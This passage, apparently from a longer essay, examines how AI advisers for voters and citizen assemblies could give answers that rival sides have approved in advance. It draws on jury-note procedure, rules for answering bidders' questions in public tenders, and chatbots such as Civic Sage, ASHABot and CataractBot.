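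### A note from the jury room

When jurors in a US federal court have a question during deliberations, they write the judge a note. Under the trial manual of the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, judges should show both sides the question, suggest a response, hear objections and alternatives, and tell the lawyers the final wording before the jury gets it. All of this goes on the record. The judge decides the final wording, and neither side can veto it.

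The leading case is *Rogers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. George Rogers stood trial for threatening the life of President Nixon. After deliberating for almost two hours, the jurors asked whether the judge would accept the verdict "Guilty as charged with extreme mercy of the Court". The judge had the marshal tell them yes, without informing Rogers or his lawyer. Five minutes later the jury returned that verdict.

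The judge's answer of yes was accurate, since he would accept such a verdict. But Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, thought the answer might have won over hesitant jurors by making the recommendation look like an acceptable compromise. The judge should at least have told the jurors that the recommendation would not bind him and that sentencing was not their job. Any defense lawyer would have asked him to add this.

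The court file contained the jury's note, with the time and the judge's response, but Rogers's lawyer apparently learned of the answer only after the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case on a different point. By the time the Court overturned the conviction, Rogers had left prison once. Organizers who store an adviser's transcripts but show them to nobody until after the vote take a similar risk.

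Judge Newman (1981), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Charles S. Ronder, Appellant*, set out a four-step procedure for answering a jury's question. The jury writes its question down. The judge reads it into the record in front of the defendant and the lawyers. The lawyers then suggest answers, ideally after hearing what the judge has in mind. Finally, the judge reads the question aloud to the jurors before answering, so that every juror knows which question the judge is answering and can object if the foreman has misstated what one of them wanted to know.

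Ronder was an accountant accused of helping a client file false tax returns. His jury sent the judge a note asking "how much involvement constitutes guilt". Without showing the lawyers the note, the judge went through the elements of the offenses, but dwelt on whether the false entries were material, which nobody disputed, and said little about involvement. The jury convicted about half an hour later. The appeals court ordered a new trial without deciding that the answer was legally wrong, largely because the lawyers, if consulted, would probably have obtained answers less unfavorable to Ronder. So courts take misplaced emphasis seriously even when they can't identify a false statement.

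Approving each answer before it is given takes time. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *6.05 Communication with the Court*, a standard instruction, warns jurors that an answer "may take some time" and invites them to continue deliberating meanwhile. Newman's opinion describes five messages from the whole jury over three days, whereas Ash and colleagues' BallotBot users sent about nine each. Judges also answer only questions of law and leave the facts to the jury, but participants in an assembly mostly want facts.

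### One bidder's question, everyone's answer

A related problem arises in public tendering, where a government that explains a contract to one bidder gives that bidder an advantage over the rest. *52.214-6 Explanation to Prospective Bidders* (1984), a standard provision in US federal sealed-bid tenders, requires bidders to request explanations in writing, early enough for the reply to reach every bidder. The agency must promptly send any information it gives one bidder to all the others if they need it to bid or if lacking it would hurt them.

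The rewritten federal rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, keep this provision. They also require each bidder to acknowledge every amendment in its bid, so the agency knows the bidder received them. An adviser could similarly ask participants to confirm, before they vote, that they have seen any corrections.

Practice elsewhere is much the same. The UK Civil Service's *Supplier engagement* tells buyers to log the questions, check the responses and release them to everyone at the same time. Open Contracting Partnership's *Inform the market*, a guide to public buying, adds that buyers should remove anything that identifies the company asking. New Zealand Government Procurement's *Answering supplier questions* suggests closing questions about a week before the deadline, so that buyers have time to write the answers and suppliers have time to use them.

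Bidders have one protection fewer than the parties to a trial, because they see the answer when everyone else does and so cannot object to it first. In the jury procedure, opponents see the answer in advance, every decision-maker receives it, and a record exists for anyone who later wants to complain. A private chat has none of these features. Both procedures work because people ask few questions and can wait for the answers.

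### Writing the answers first

Participants don't have to wait if the rival sides have approved the answers before anyone asks. The organizer builds a bank of replies, and the software selects from it. *Augmenting Compliance-Guaranteed Customer Service Chatbots* (2024) describes how companies do this. They store pairs of questions and answers, compare each customer's question with the stored ones, and return the answer paired with the closest match. The software can't invent anything because it only returns stored text. The Lausanne chatbots also had prepared responses, but Hausladen and colleagues gave those responses to a language model that composed its own replies.

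Because people phrase things differently, each stored question needs many variants, which the customer service study uses a language model to write. The variants should be diverse but keep the original meaning, which is harder than it sounds. If "Will my rent go up?" is stored as a variant of "Will rents go up?", a tenant who asks it will get an approved answer about average rents and take it as a forecast for one apartment. Reviewers should therefore approve the question variants as well as the answers. For two hundred replies with twenty variants each, they would have 4,000 short lines to read, which takes about eleven hours at ten seconds a line.

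Approval doesn't make a text good. Rawte, Scott and colleagues (2024) collected the official questions and answers that all 50 US states publish for voters in *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?* Georgia's answer about the registration deadline begins "You can register any time", and only then says that people must register at least 30 days before an election to vote in it. A chatbot that returned this answer word for word would have perfect fidelity, but some readers would stop after the first sentence. Georgia's texts were among the easiest to read of any state's, so plain language did not prevent this problem. With a prepared reply, the state would have to fix the sentence only once.

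### Civic Sage: checked facts, but whose sentences?

Vote Smart, a nonpartisan organization that has compiled records on American politicians for more than thirty years, offers a chatbot that seems close to this design. On the product's page, *Civic Sage*, Vote Smart promises that the chatbot works only within the organization's verified data and does not generate opinions, arguments or persuasive content.

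The same page promises clear answers "in plain language" from "advanced AI", but describes no step for a person to approve the wording of a reply. BriefGlance's *Can AI Be Nonpartisan?* (2026), an article on the launch in April, says that the chatbot retrieves facts and does not create answers. But it also says that the system probably uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes the sentences. If so, Vote Smart's researchers have vetted the data but not the answers, which is roughly the same situation as BallotBot's. Vote Smart's page gives no figures for accuracy or for the share of questions that Civic Sage can answer.

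Leaving out arguments removes one source of slant. This suits questions such as how a senator voted, but it suits ballot measures less well, because a voter deciding on the minimum wage needs to know what each side expects to happen. Selecting facts can also introduce slant. According to BriefGlance, Vote Smart's data include ratings of politicians by more than 100 interest groups, among them the NAACP and the National Rifle Association. A reply to "Is my senator any good?" could open with either group's rating without saying anything false.

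### How far 200 replies go

Suppose the roughly 6,600 questions put to BallotBot came down to 200 distinct ones. That assumption isn't far-fetched. When Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit, tested a chatbot for community health workers, it collected 197 questions that the workers often asked (*ASHABot*, 2024).

At fifteen minutes per reply, each campaign would need 50 hours to review all 200 replies, less than a quarter of the time one person would need to check all of BallotBot's answers after voters had read them. It would still take 50 hours if a million voters asked those 200 questions. The bank would in effect be a second briefing booklet that people read by asking questions. At BallotBot's average of 96 words per answer, it would run to about 48 pages, nearly the length of the information pack for Meta's 2023 forum.

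Real questions won't stop at 200. The comment on the Ninth Circuit's *6.24 Communication with Court*, a model jury instruction, concedes that it is not always possible to anticipate every question, and a jury has sat through the entire trial. Suppose instead that there are 2,000 distinct questions, and that the second most common comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern. The *n* most common questions then account for this share of everything people ask:

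(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2000)

| Approved replies | Review time for each side | Share of questions covered | Questions left over, out of 6,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 hours | 63% | 2,400 |
| 200 | 50 hours | 72% | 1,900 |
| 400 | 100 hours | 80% | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 250 hours | 92% | 560 |

The first hundred prepared replies answer most of the questions jurors ask, and each further increase in coverage costs more than the last. Organizers with a small budget should probably spend it on getting the answers to common questions right.

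Most people will hit a gap sooner or later because they ask several questions. Even if the bank covered 95 percent of questions, and each question were independent, someone who asked nine would get approved replies to all of them only about 63 percent of the time. Follow-ups are the hardest to cover, because a question like "And who pays for that?" can't be matched to a prepared reply until the software works out what "that" refers to, which it may get wrong.

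### When the wrong reply comes back

Some stored question is always the closest match, however poor, so the operator has to set a minimum similarity below which the adviser says it has no answer. If the minimum is high, the adviser turns away people whose questions it could have answered, and if it is low, the adviser gives fluent, approved replies that answer a different question from the one asked.

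Similarly worded questions can also need different answers. Rawte and colleagues quote official registration deadlines of 10 days before an election in Massachusetts, 15 in California and 30 in Georgia. Voters in all three states will type the same question, and a bank of prepared replies that doesn't account for where they live will give some of them another state's deadline. *CataractBot* (2024), a study of a chatbot for eye-surgery patients, similarly warns that developers who reuse stored replies must match them carefully to the kind of patient as well as to the phrasing.

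Under the Ninth Circuit manual, a judge may answer a jury's question by pointing to the existing instructions only if they state the law correctly and generally address what the jury asked. In *United States v. Kirby*, Judge Phillips (2025) wrote that when the instructions have a gap, telling jurors to reread them does not help and might even lead them to convict on a misunderstanding. Similarly, an AI adviser that returns its nearest approved paragraph does not help a participant whose question the approved text fails to cover, and might mislead them.

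A simple safeguard is to copy Newman's fourth step and print the stored question above each reply. If someone asks what the street redesign would cost residents and sees "What will the project cost the city?" above the reply, they can tell that the software picked the wrong question. This adds only one line of text, though it won't help a participant who reads only the answer.

### Choosing among approved replies

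Rivals can approve every prepared reply in a bank and still end up with a slanted adviser, because the software selects which replies each person sees. The closest parallel in court is the readback, in which part of the testimony is read again at the jurors' request. The jurors have already heard it, and both sides had a chance to object. Judges are still wary, because repeating one passage may give it undue emphasis. The Ninth Circuit manual therefore advises that jurors should ordinarily hear all of a witness's testimony, including the cross-examination, and be reminded to weigh all the evidence.

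A bank of prepared replies on rent control might include one about what tenants would save and another about apartments that developers might not build. Either would be a reasonable match for the question "Would this be good for people like me?" If the software tends to send the first to tenants and the second to landlords, each group hears the case it was already inclined to believe, even though both campaigns approved both replies.

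The courts' remedy also works fairly well for a bank of prepared replies. On any disputed point, the bank should hold a single reply that contains both sides' arguments, and reviewers should approve it as a whole. This makes replies longer, and people who asked a narrow question will have to read something they didn't ask for.

Slant is also far easier to find in a bank of prepared answers than in freshly written ones. Each side grades 200 texts once, and the software can then count how often it showed each one and to whom. Organizers can't tell from the counts alone whether a lean came from how the software matched answers to questions or from what people chose to ask, so they would still need to test how the adviser treats different people.

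### When nothing in the bank fits

When no prepared reply fits a question, the adviser can refuse to answer. Refusing is honest but tiresome, and it lets organizers suppress a subject by never writing a reply about it. Referring the question to someone who can answer it is better.

ASHABot, the chatbot for health workers, searches material that doctors have curated. If it finds no answer, it forwards the question to several nurses, has a language model combine their responses into a consensus, and sends that back. Doctors approve any addition to the stored material, so the next person who asks gets a checked answer. A consensus makes sense for a question with one right answer, such as when a vaccine is due. But if two campaigns were asked about rent control, merging their replies would hide the disagreement that voters need to know about, so it would be better to print both replies under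 the campaigns' names.

People can approve drafted answers at a modest pace. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024), a later study of CataractBot, reports that 318 users sent 1,992 messages over 24 weeks, about twelve a day, and that seven experts checked the answers. The experts rated 84.52 percent of the medical answers accurate and complete. But they checked answers only after CataractBot had sent them, so patients could read the other 15 percent or so before anyone corrected them. The first CataractBot study suggested withholding each answer until an expert had verified it. That would be feasible for a hospital at twelve messages a day, but not for a statewide referendum unless a bank of prepared replies covered most questions and people handled only the rest.

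The later study also proposes reusing answers that experts have approved repeatedly, so that routine checking can build up a bank of prepared replies. The experts didn't always agree, so the researchers suggest giving each one a separate part of the knowledge base to avoid contradictions.

Having a second AI approve answers would remove the bottleneck, but the result depends on how readily that AI reaches a decision. *GRACE* (2026) compares a language model with graduate students as judges of 29 proposed additions to a knowledge base. The model confirmed 10, rejected 6 and abstained on 13. The students confirmed 11, rejected 17 and abstained on one. The study had no answer key, so nobody knows whose judgments were right. A model could usefully sort drafts for human reviewers, who could start with those on which it abstained. But unlike an opponent, it has no stake in the outcome to make it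 read carefully.

Once a new answer passes review, the organizer can publish it in a log shared with everyone, without the asker's name. At a weekend assembly, participants could submit unanswered questions by Saturday evening, both sides could review the draft answers overnight, and everyone could have the results on Sunday morning. Some answers will raise an argument that the briefing didn't mention. Under the Ninth Circuit manual, when a judge's added instruction brings a new theory into a trial, the parties should get a chance to argue about it. The organizer could likewise let the other side add a response to the log entry.

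Nobody will read a whole log of several hundred entries. A sensible test, taken from the tendering rule, is to send information to every participant if going without it would put them at a disadvantage. In the Lausanne experiment, everyone would receive the price of the street redesign, while answers about leaf collection could stay in the searchable log.

A buyer who answers late can extend the deadline for bids, but an election official usually can't move polling day. In an election with early voting, some people will have voted before the later answers appear, so the organizer would have to gather most of the questions before the first ballots go out.
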